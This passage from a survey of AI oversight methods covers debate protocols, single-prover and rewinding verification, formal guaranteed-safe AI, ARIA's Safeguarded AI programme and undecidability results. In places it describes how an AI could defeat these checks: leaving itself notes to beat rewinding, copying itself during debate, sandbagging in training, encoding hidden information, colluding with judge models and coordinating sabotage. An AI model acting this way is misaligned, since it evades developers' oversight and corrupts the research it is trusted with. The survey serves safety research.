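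The main theorem concerns averages over many questions, so it allows occasional wrong answers. Its proof builds Bob's strategy with a procedure that requires the true answers and that nobody could run in practice. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will produce him. The main theorem in the 2025 version had an error caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers found the error and corrected it for the 2026 version.

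### One prover without an opponent

Debate requires two AIs of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi consider this unrealistic and have the verifier question a single prover instead. No such method can work for every task that uses human judgement, because when the result depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all. They therefore study robust tasks, whose results stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong.

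Suppose a task uses 100,000 human judgements and its result would survive errors in any 1 per cent of them. A prover that reports a false result must have misreported more than 1,000 judgements. If people check 300 judgements at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the misreported ones. Checking 300 would also be enough for a task with 100 million judgements. The protocol also makes the prover show that the result follows from the reported judgements, and stops it from changing them once it knows which ones people will check.

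Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps against random human error, but not when a single fault decides the result. Suppose a contract is safe to sign only if all 1,000 clauses are acceptable, and nine people judge each clause. Five wrong answers about one clause, out of 9,000 answers in total, can change the result, and finding one of them takes about 1,800 random checks on average. It would be easier to ask one person about all 1,000 clauses. Debate works well here because an honest Bob can point to the bad clause.

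Chen and her co-authors also have a protocol that queries the oracle only once, if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. A database can be converted into this form. Human judgement is harder to convert, because the conversion adds questions that mean nothing to a person.

Some of these protocols rely on cryptography, so they are secure only against provers that can't break it. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* removes the need for conversation, but it assumes that a mathematical problem called learning with errors is hard to solve. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) doubt that relying on such assumptions is wise. They cite recent results found by AI, still under review, that would weaken a widely used form of encryption.

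Their alternative relies on saving a model's state and restoring it later. The verifier asks a question, restores the prover to its state before the question, and asks a different one. The prover can't tailor its second answer to the first because its restored state has no record of the first exchange. For robust tasks, this gives a guarantee against provers with unlimited computing power, without cryptography.

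In an experiment with computations that consulted an image classifier up to 67 million times, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries. Checking was faster than repeating the computation when the computation consulted the classifier more than about seven million times. However, the guarantee fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, an AI that could leave itself a note on another machine could use it to keep its answers consistent.

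### Judges who make mistakes and agents who stay misaligned

All these protocols treat human judgement as the definition of a correct answer. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc study the case where the person carrying out the checks sometimes gets them wrong. Their guarantee requires whoever uses the method to supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake.

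One example is a person checking that a table of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B. She picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. A wrong product fails this check at least half the time. It passes five checks at most about 3 per cent of the time, or 5 per cent if she overlooks one mismatch in ten. More checks would catch more wrong products but also give her more chances to reject a correct one. If she wrongly fails 2 per cent of correct comparisons, she accepts a correct product 90 per cent of the time after five checks and 67 per cent of the time after twenty.

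The outcome of a debate also depends on how many debaters there are and what they want. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers agents who know which of two answers is true. Each mainly wants the human to choose its own answer, but slightly prefers the human to be wrong. The agents announce their answers in turn, and those who back the winning answer have an equal chance of being chosen. The evidence slightly favours the true answer, so that answer wins a tie.

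Two such agents tell the truth, because if the first lied, the second could contradict it and win alone. With a third agent, all of them lie. If the first told the truth, the second could lie, and the third would decide which side had the majority. The third has the same chance of being chosen on either side, so its slight preference for error makes it join the liar. The first agent foresees this and lies, and the others do best by agreeing with it, so no debate takes place.

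Sornwanee proves that, under these assumptions, the agents tell the truth when there is an even number of them and lie when the number is odd. If the agents are slightly benevolent but the evidence slightly favours the false answer, the pattern reverses. A designer who wanted to use this result would need to know the agents' preferences in fine detail.

### What a correct verdict guarantees

Under the assumptions of the debate theorems, the protocol gives the answer people would reach if they had time to judge every step of a task and combine their judgements according to the agreed rules. If people share a mistaken belief that affects the task, the protocol's answer will reflect that belief.

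The theorems show that telling the truth is a debater's best way to win. They don't show that honesty is its goal, and they don't cover what it does outside the debate. An AI could answer every question correctly while copying itself to another computer, because copying isn't a move in the game.

Even within the debate, a correct verdict leaves the prover some freedom in what it says. An adviser could answer a client's question correctly but choose which true facts to mention so that the client also wants to buy certain shares. Holland and colleagues show that something similar can happen in doubly-efficient debate. When K is 1, the judge rejects an estimate only if it appears to be off by at least 1/600, so Alice can shift her estimates slightly to convey information unrelated to the question and still win. Each shift conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number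 of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist over several rounds, which makes it harder to convey information this way but gives the judge more work.

### The premises of a debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The AI works in a sealed datacentre for about 12 hours, sends back a report, and then developers reset the datacentre. They trained it by debate and continue to do so while it works. Buhl and her co-authors did not think that anyone could yet make a strong safety argument this way, because it needs several premises that the theorems don't supply:

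- **The debaters have learned to play well.** A model might deliberately avoid certain good arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Developers would need evidence that it isn't giving up large rewards in this way, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody knows how to get it.
- **Human judges make few systematic errors.** Random errors average out over many debates, but a shared bias teaches the AI to exploit it. A second model would imitate the judges in most debates to save time, so it must imitate them accurately and not collude with the debaters.
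- **Arguments can establish the truth.** An experienced researcher may recognise a promising experiment without being able to justify it step by step. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who saw only one subclaim would miss this.
- **Most of the arguments are stable.** Otherwise prover-estimator debate would return no answer to many of the questions that developers ask.
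- **The AI stays honest during use.** Training has to continue often enough to correct any decline before it matters.
- **A few errors can't cause a disaster.** The theorems allow some wrong answers, and a hostile AI might choose where to make them.

To see what the last premise requires, suppose the AI takes 50,000 actions in a run and at most one in a thousand is bad, which leaves up to 50 bad actions. Buhl and her co-authors assume the worst case, in which the AI coordinates all of them to do as much harm as possible. The run is safe only if 50 actions are too few to cause unacceptable harm. If a single action could cause that much harm, continued training would come too late to help, and developers would need evidence that the AI would behave well even when it doesn't expect debate to catch it.

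## Proving that a system's actions stay within a formal safety specification

An AI that might misbehave when nobody is checking could still be safe if it could take only actions proved harmless. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose controlling powerful AI this way, without having to prove that its goals are good. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

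### Proof-carrying code

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts with proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it will satisfy a given specification. George Necula proposed the idea in the 1990s for much simpler properties. The plan adds hardware that runs only such code, and "provable contracts", which are secure devices that check a formal rule before allowing a physical action. For example, a DNA synthesis machine might require a valid proof before making a sequence. Further rules would govern how people can change the contracts, for instance by a vote.

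"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" describes a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under the paper's plan, the design software would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, chips would run only certified programs, and the synthesis machines and drones would require proofs of their own. The group would have to get past all these barriers. But manufacturers worldwide would have to adopt the new hardware, and a group with older equipment would face fewer barriers.

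Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the software people eventually deploy will generally not consist of neural networks, because their inner workings are too messy to verify. Networks would learn how to do a task, and AI systems would then turn the result into ordinary code with a proof. An AI that could convert all its own knowledge this way might already need human-level intelligence, by which point it could be too late, so they also suggest having a second AI analyse the first. They call their plan the only path to controllable AGI, partly because they think every true safety property has a proof.

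### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Stuart Russell and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. They define a guaranteed safe AI as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier derives from a world model and a safety specification. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can show that the network's outputs have acceptable effects.

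They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models have six levels:

- Level 0: there is no world model, only assumptions hidden in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained simulator predicts what will happen, but nobody can inspect its reasoning.
- Level 2: machine learning produces models of cause and effect, which people test against models from the scientific literature.
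- Level 3: human experts fully audit the models of cause and effect.
- Level 4: someone has formally verified that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: there is no world model because the specification holds in every possible world.

Specifications range from level 0, which means having no specification, to level 7, which covers everything humans might want in any context. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. At level 3, people write formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to define. At level 4, the specification uses formal logic but relies on neural networks to recognise concepts such as "person". At level 6, people write a comprehensive formal specification by hand.

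Verifiers can be ranked on eleven levels, from 0 to 10. The lowest rely on tests, and the middle ones on automated searches for failures. At level 8, the search can also measure how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 gives an upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need at least level 8. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a proof checker can confirm the limit.

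A high level in one component doesn't make up for a low level in another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator is only as reliable as the simulator. However, one system can combine different levels, for example by using a rigorous model of a car's sensors and a rougher one of pedestrians.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of actions a person might take and requiring the proof to cover all of them. For example, a model might let pedestrians move in any direction at up to three metres per second. This avoids having to predict anyone's behaviour, but if the range is too narrow, the proof won't cover someone who sprints into the road. If the range is wide enough to include jumping in front of passing cars, no car will be able to drive past a pedestrian.

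### How a certificate works

A certificate is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes that AI systems do the hard work of finding certificates, which a simple, formally verified program would then check.

Suppose an AI orders a medicine for a hospital that starts with 20 crates. According to the world model, under the AI's ordering policy the stock rises by one crate each day with probability 2/3 and otherwise falls by one. The specification allows at most a one in a million chance of ever running out. Simulating a few years couldn't prove that the policy meets this limit, because the hospital might run out later.

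The AI offers the function V(n) = 1/2ⁿ as a certificate, where n is the number of crates. The checker confirms three facts:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is 1 when the stock is zero.
3. The average value of V doesn't rise from one day to the next, because

   (2/3) × 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + (1/3) × 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/2ⁿ.

V starts at 1/2²⁰, and its average can't rise. V is 1 whenever the hospital runs out, so if that happened with a probability higher than 1/2²⁰, those cases alone would push the average above its starting value. The probability of ever running out is therefore at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

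A system can also use proofs while it is running. In one design that Dalrymple mentions, a verifier approves an action only if a simple backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state. If the verifier finds a problem or runs out of time, the backup takes over. For example, a drone could fly further from its base only if the backup would still have enough battery to land it. By induction, the drone can always land safely, even if the main controller is an unverified neural network. The proof still depends on the model of the battery and the weather.

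Dalrymple also gives a sample specification for harm. The probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. This works well for a new system, but less well for one people already rely on. If an AI runs the power grid and doing nothing would cause a blackout, the specification wouldn't count harm the AI does to people the blackout would have harmed.

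### When the world model leaves something out

The hospital's certificate limits the risk to one in a million if the world model is right. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits a route to harm, such as a refrigerator failure that spoils every crate at once. The overall bound is then

0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001,

or about 1 per cent. Starting with 40 crates would reduce the certified risk to less than one in a trillion, but the overall bound would still be about 1 per cent.

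The actual risk may be much lower than this bound. If the omitted route leads to a shortage only one time in a thousand, the total risk is about 11 in a million. But this assumes that nobody is looking for the omission. A hostile AI that noticed the unreliable refrigerator could switch it off, raising the risk to nearly 1 per cent.

Errors can also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model whose probability of being wrong at each of n steps is at most ε. A policy that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this minimum is 99 per cent over 100 steps but 37 per cent over 10,000.

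Proponents of this approach give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. Second, an AI that could carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models must be possible too. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

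The last reply is a good reason to write a world model, but the second is weaker. A proof of safety has to cover every plan that might cause a disaster, which takes a much more complete model than an AI needs to understand one plan that works. An AI might also have an accurate model that nobody can extract, or do serious damage by accident without one.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A system could consider many theories of the world instead of a single world model, and judge actions cautiously when the theories disagree. Bengio favours this Bayesian approach, in which the system assigns each theory an initial probability and revises it as data come in.

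Suppose there are two theories about the risk of releasing a chemical. Under the first, which has a probability of 95 per cent, the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent. Under the second, which has a probability of 5 per cent, it is 50 per cent. The weighted average is about 2.6 per cent, which might be acceptable if the chemical is very useful. But if the second theory is true, the real risk is 50 per cent. A cautious predictor reports the highest risk under any plausible theory, and blocks the release until further data have made the second theory implausible.

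Bengio and colleagues have proved bounds of this kind. In a simple version, the predictor treats a theory as plausible if its current probability is at least α. Let p be the initial probability of the true theory. If α is at most δp, then:

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always remains plausible, so the reported risk is never lower than the true risk.

The proof resembles the hospital example. It uses the ratio of the true theory's initial probability to its current probability. This ratio starts at 1, and its average can't rise if the data really come from the true theory. The chance that it ever goes above 1/δ is therefore at most δ. As long as the ratio stays at or below 1/δ, the true theory's probability is at least δp and the predictor keeps that theory. For example, if p is at least one in a thousand and δ is 1 per cent, α can be 1 in 100,000. The predictor then never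 has to use more than 100,000 theories at a time, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

This guarantee holds only if the predictor considers the true theory and designers know roughly how small that theory's initial probability could be. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the true theory is missing, the guarantee has the same problem as the hospital's certificate. Each theory must also define harm. The guarantee also requires exact probabilities, which are usually too hard to compute. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate them, and expect the approximation to improve with larger networks and more training.

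Caution can also make a system useless. A strange theory might fit all the data so far but predict that the next action will be a disaster. No past observation counts against it, so the predictor can ignore it only if its initial probability was low enough. If designers raise α to exclude more of these theories, they may also exclude the true one.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail wouldn't need to share human values, but it would need to report its estimates honestly. A theorem supporting the proposal assumes that the predictor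 computes its probabilities correctly, so it can't prove that a trained network has no goals.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification won't provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His first objection is that proofs are about symbols, while AI systems act in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in the Perseverance rover's landing software, but the proof didn't guarantee a safe landing on Mars, or even rule out a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

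Omohundro replies that engineers already build millions of reliable bridges by following design rules. An AI could prove that its design follows the same rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting an expert. A critic answers that these rules work because engineers want bridges to stay up. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules left out. Omohundro agrees that today's rules aren't good enough against powerful adversaries, and wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversary. But someone would have to specify that class, and a superintelligence might not belong to it.

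Dickson's second objection is that biology and society are too complicated to model. To prove that a new virus was harmless, he says, people would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. It might be even harder to prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, since the effect depends on who repeats it and where.

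Omohundro says that under his and Tegmark's proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine can't make any others. He says they never proposed a system to determine which sequences are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise mention machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. This goal is much more realistic, but it relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe. Dickson had some reason to think the proposal was more ambitious, because Tegmark and Omohundro did write that design software would have to prove its designs safe for humans.

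Even a perfect model would need data about the current state of the world. Dickson points out that Google's researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring these facts from observations and allowing conservatively for what remains unknown. This is reasonable, but a cautious model that covers everything a drug might do to the body could rule out useful drugs.

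Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but doubts that it will help enough with modelling until it is already superintelligent. Omohundro replies that AI is also getting better at translating textbooks and engineering manuals into formal language. This would make existing knowledge easier to use in proofs, but wouldn't supply the knowledge of biology or society that nobody has yet.

Another objection is that a machine may not match the proof about it. A customer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser, but she can't easily tell whether her own synthesiser has a faulty component or a secret back door. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that makes itself unusable by erasing its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. They list formal models of tamper detection among the problems still to be solved.

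Dickson also complains that advocates present estimates as guarantees. When someone asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power, Omohundro accepted that proof can't prevent physical failures in general, and said the aim is to put accurate bounds on their probability. But engineers estimate how often generators fail by observing them, so a bound that depends on the failure rate depends on an estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues even count an estimated upper bound as a guarantee if it would converge with enough computing power. I think Dickson is right that "guarantee" is misleading here. But he goes too far in saying that advocates mostly expect failure rates of zero, because their definition explicitly allows some risk.

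### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it around a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI operate only within agreed limits:

1. Experts and AI assistants write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and people review every change to it.
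2. Stakeholders agree on how much risk is acceptable, and AI assistants help them to turn this into a formal specification.
3. Developers train an AI to run the grid in a way that is easy to verify.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that it meets the specification.
5. If the checker accepts the proof, people can deploy the AI.

The assistants in the first two steps would be limited to roughly human-level ability, while the AI that runs the grid might be far more capable than people.

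The original plan had three parts: languages and software for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only with quantitative guarantees. He calculated that they might agree if doing so made the world safe within 15 years and provided more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

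In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning work and moved its £18 million to the tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple gives his reasons in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. He was about to choose a team for the work, but thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant. As a first demonstration, he suggested a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from cyberattacks.

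In 2026 the programme also dropped its planned funding call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was based on the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available. ARIA now considers this hypothesis false. Demonstrating a safer way to deploy such an AI does less to reduce the danger if anyone can use it directly. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser.

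In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds a political reason. She writes that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. It still aims to verify physical systems and scientific models later, if the tools become good enough. She also lists unsolved problems, including how to show that a proof is about the system in question, which was one of Dickson's objections. How much AI can help with verification depends on how reliable and well-intentioned the AI is.

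The new focus makes the world model much simpler, because a firewall deals with digital messages and its designers can define exactly which ones it should let through. Earlier work suggests that verified software can also survive real attacks. In HACMS, an American military research programme, components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. ARIA doesn't say that it changed course because physical systems are too hard to model, but the new focus is closer to what Dickson expected verification to be good for than to the original plan.

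ARIA's first call for cybersecurity projects, which closed on 1 July 2026, invited some teams to build verified software and others to attack it. A second call, described on a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, opened on 4 September, with quarterly application reviews and a first deadline of 31 October. Teams must use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and must state what kinds of attack the proofs cover. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break each system. If that team breaks software that has a valid proof, it will have found an attack that the specification or the threat model left out.

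## The case that no such guarantee is possible

Some computer scientists argue that nobody could prove a superintelligence safe, even with a perfect specification. Roman Yampolskiy makes the broadest claim. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), which he co-wrote, argues that to control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. Today's systems are black boxes, so nobody can explain their choices. To predict what a superintelligence would do, people would have to be about as intelligent as it is. If they can neither explain nor predict its choices, they can't verify their conclusions about it either. The paper adds that even mathematical proofs and software deserve only probabilistic confidence, and that this is unacceptable when the stakes are so high.

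Yampolskiy's earlier *On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further and claims that even if someone could build a safe AI, no one could prove it was safe. It quotes Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AI is feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

These arguments are informal. The mathematical case comes from computability theory, which studies what computers can work out in a finite time, however long.

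### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually stops. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Suppose that a program H could. Then someone could write a program G that takes the code of any program p and does the following:

1. It asks H whether p halts when p receives its own code as input.
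2. If H answers yes, G runs for ever. If H answers no, G stops.

G can take its own code as input. If H predicts that G will then halt, G runs forever. If H predicts that G won't halt, G stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, use this result to show that no algorithm can decide whether every program is safe. For any computation, consider a program that does two things:

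1. It runs the computation in isolation, where it can't affect anyone.
2. If the computation finishes, the program harms people.

Suppose a program runs some computation and then causes harm only if that computation halts. The program is safe exactly when the computation never halts. An algorithm that could decide, for every program, whether it is safe could therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

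Even a short program can be hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture is unproved, so nobody knows whether the program will ever open the safe.

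Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others don't. The proof is similar. Suppose a program that does nothing lacks the property, and a program q has it. For any computation, we can build a program that silently runs the computation and then behaves like q. This program has the property exactly when the computation halts. If the program that does nothing has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

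Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour, so it doesn't stop anyone from checking whether the code is less than 100 lines long. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that the theorem does apply to whether a program is superintelligent, so people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived.

### One system or every system

The theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, but not a proof about one particular program. For example, the lift controller is provably safe in its world model, even though no algorithm can give the right answer for every possible controller. *On Controllability of AI* is therefore wrong if it means that no safe system can be proved safe.

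Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. They reported that nobody had proved whether about 40 machines with only five working states ever stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, but no algorithm can settle the question for machines of every size.

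Alfonseca and colleagues argue that the methods engineers use to verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, won't help with superintelligence. To solve problems like epidemics and climate change, they say, a superintelligence would need to run arbitrary programs and take in the state of the whole world. Their proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence assumes that it can simulate any program and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans.

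A machine can run any program and still be provably unable to take a particular action. For example, an interpreter could run whatever program it receives but skip every instruction to open the safe. It could carry out any computation, so no algorithm could always predict whether it would finish, but it would never open the safe. Even the Goldbach program is provably safe inside this interpreter, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

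The interpreter also shows that a proof of safety need not make a system less useful. Suppose a program never opens the safe, but nobody can prove it. Running the program inside the interpreter makes it slower but otherwise changes nothing, because the interpreter has no instructions to skip. Every safe program therefore has a provably safe counterpart that does the same things.

However, this works only if the interpreter can recognise a harmful action in time and block it without causing harm. That is easy when the action is opening a safe, but much harder when it is sending a message that might start a war. Blocking an action can also be dangerous, for example if the program controls a patient's ventilator.

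### Checkers that can answer "unknown"

A checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe program. A sound checker doesn't have to approve every safe program, so it can answer "unknown" and refuse permission when it finds no proof.

Pérez-Acle asks what such a checker can achieve when an AI writes programs and a gatekeeper decides whether to run them. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for approving programs and another for rejecting them, and every decision needs evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. He considers three requirements separately:

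- **Safety:** the program never opens the safe. Running a program will eventually reveal any violation, but no rulebook can approve all the safe programs and no unsafe ones.
- **Confidentiality:** what the program publishes doesn't depend on a secret. No rulebook can identify exactly the programs that comply, or exactly those that don't.
- **Responsiveness:** the program eventually answers every request. Again, neither rulebook can be complete.

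Pérez-Acle proves that a rulebook can identify exactly the programs that meet a requirement only if, for every program that meets it, some finite record of events settles that it does. For example, a record can show that a program published a signed statement before doing anything else, and nothing the program does later can change that. But a finite record can't establish that something will never happen, or that it will eventually happen for every one of infinitely many requests, so no rulebook can identify exactly the programs that meet requirements of these kinds.

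He also shows how to construct a program that never opens the safe but that a given sound rulebook can't approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rulebook approved the program, the safe would be opened and the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore never approves it, so the program searches forever and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's approvals.

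A time limit makes safety decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program in isolation until the limit. But no checker that is always right can always be much faster than this. A program could run a fast checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted before time ran out. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, and only the checker that ran each program for the full time was always right.

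These problems are rare in programs that nobody designed to cause them. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running them for 128 steps exposed every violation. A superintelligence might write programs to defeat the checker, so this figure isn't very reassuring. But if the checker is sound, such a program can only make it return "unknown", and the gatekeeper then won't run it.

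Engineers already use checkers like this. The eBPF verifier, for instance, lets a program extend an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the program is safe. The provable contracts that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would treat an AI's actions the same way.

The drawback is that the gatekeeper also refuses some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this for a very crude rule, which approves a program only if it contains no forbidden instruction. The rule approved 71.9 per cent of the safe programs among small models with three states but only 47.3 per cent among those with five, though better checkers would approve more.

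A gatekeeper may not need to approve every safe program. Let P be the set of all safe programs and O the set of programs that people need to run. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can approve everything in O and nothing unsafe if and only if there is a set A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

and an algorithm can decide which programs belong to A. No theorem about all programs determines whether such a set exists for the programs people would want from a superintelligence.

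### Gödel's completeness theorem

Omohundro uses Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that every true safety property has a proof. If he is right, people who searched for long enough could always find a proof that a safe system is safe.

In 1929, Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem for first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. According to the theorem, if a statement is true in every collection of objects that satisfies a set of axioms, then it can be proved from those axioms.

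The axioms may also be true of structures other than the one we care about. For example, the standard axioms for the whole numbers allow "nonstandard" structures, which contain all the ordinary numbers followed by further objects. A program might do no harm at any ordinary step but do harm at a nonstandard step in one of these structures. No real machine would reach that step, so the program is safe. But its safety isn't true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, so the axioms don't prove it.

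The halting problem shows that if an algorithm can list a set of true axioms, some safe programs can't be proved safe from them. Suppose instead that every safe program could be. Then you could test any program by simulating it while searching through all the proofs. Eventually, either the simulation would show the program doing harm or the search would find a proof that it was safe. This would decide the safety of every program, which is impossible.

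Adding axioms can help with particular programs. Anyone who assumes that a rulebook is sound can prove that the program designed to defeat it is safe. But the same argument then applies to the larger set of axioms. In another unreviewed preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out that second-order logic does not avoid this problem. It can describe the whole numbers without allowing nonstandard structures, but it has no complete system of proof.

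Omohundro's claim is true for a fully specified program that runs for a fixed number of steps on a known input, since a record of every step is a proof of what it did. He also advises engineers who can't prove how long a search will take to give it a time limit and a safe fallback instead of making safety depend on the answer. This advice doesn't rely on the completeness theorem.

### Machines that always halt

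Melo, Máximo and colleagues, in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024; a version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025), propose building AI that always halts. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But they argue that engineers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems by starting from a few components proven to have the desired property and combining them in ways that preserve it.

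An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, engineers could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output. This is impossible in practice, because even 1,000 bits allow about 10³⁰¹ inputs. A network that runs in a loop, such as an AI agent that keeps acting until it outputs a stop signal, might never halt. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces it to stop after a set number of steps.

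Knowing that a program always halts isn't enough to make its safety decidable if its input can be any length. Consider a program that receives a number n, runs some computation for n steps, and does harm if the computation has finished by then. The program always halts, but it is safe for every n exactly when the computation never halts, so no algorithm can decide whether every program of this kind is safe. Checking every input works only because the network's input has a fixed length.

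Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking a property on one finite machine does not prove it for all finite machines. He cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide which statements of first-order logic are true in every finite structure. But individual statements can still have proofs. For example, the proof about the lift does not depend on the number of floors, so it covers buildings of every height.

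Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that avoids checking every input in advance. A "judge" program checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a default output known to be acceptable. The combined system is provably aligned according to the judge, as long as the network and the judge always halt, but writing the judge is the hard part.

The filter also shows that a system can be proved safe and still be useless, because if the network produces nothing acceptable, the system gives the default output every time. A more useful proof would show that a system is safe while it also does something valuable, such as designing a new medicine, and none of these theorems shows that such a proof is impossible.

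### Systems that rewrite themselves

A system that is safe today might rewrite itself into one that isn't. Gumbau Mezquita considers a fixed rule that turns any program into its next version, where what the new version does depends only on what the old one did. He proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the old and new versions either both have a property or both lack it. The theorem requires the following:

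- A program that never produces an output lacks the property, and so does its next version.
- At least one program has the property, but its next version doesn't.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying the same in this respect. The first condition is odd for safety because it counts an idle machine as unsafe, and it better suits a property like always giving an answer.

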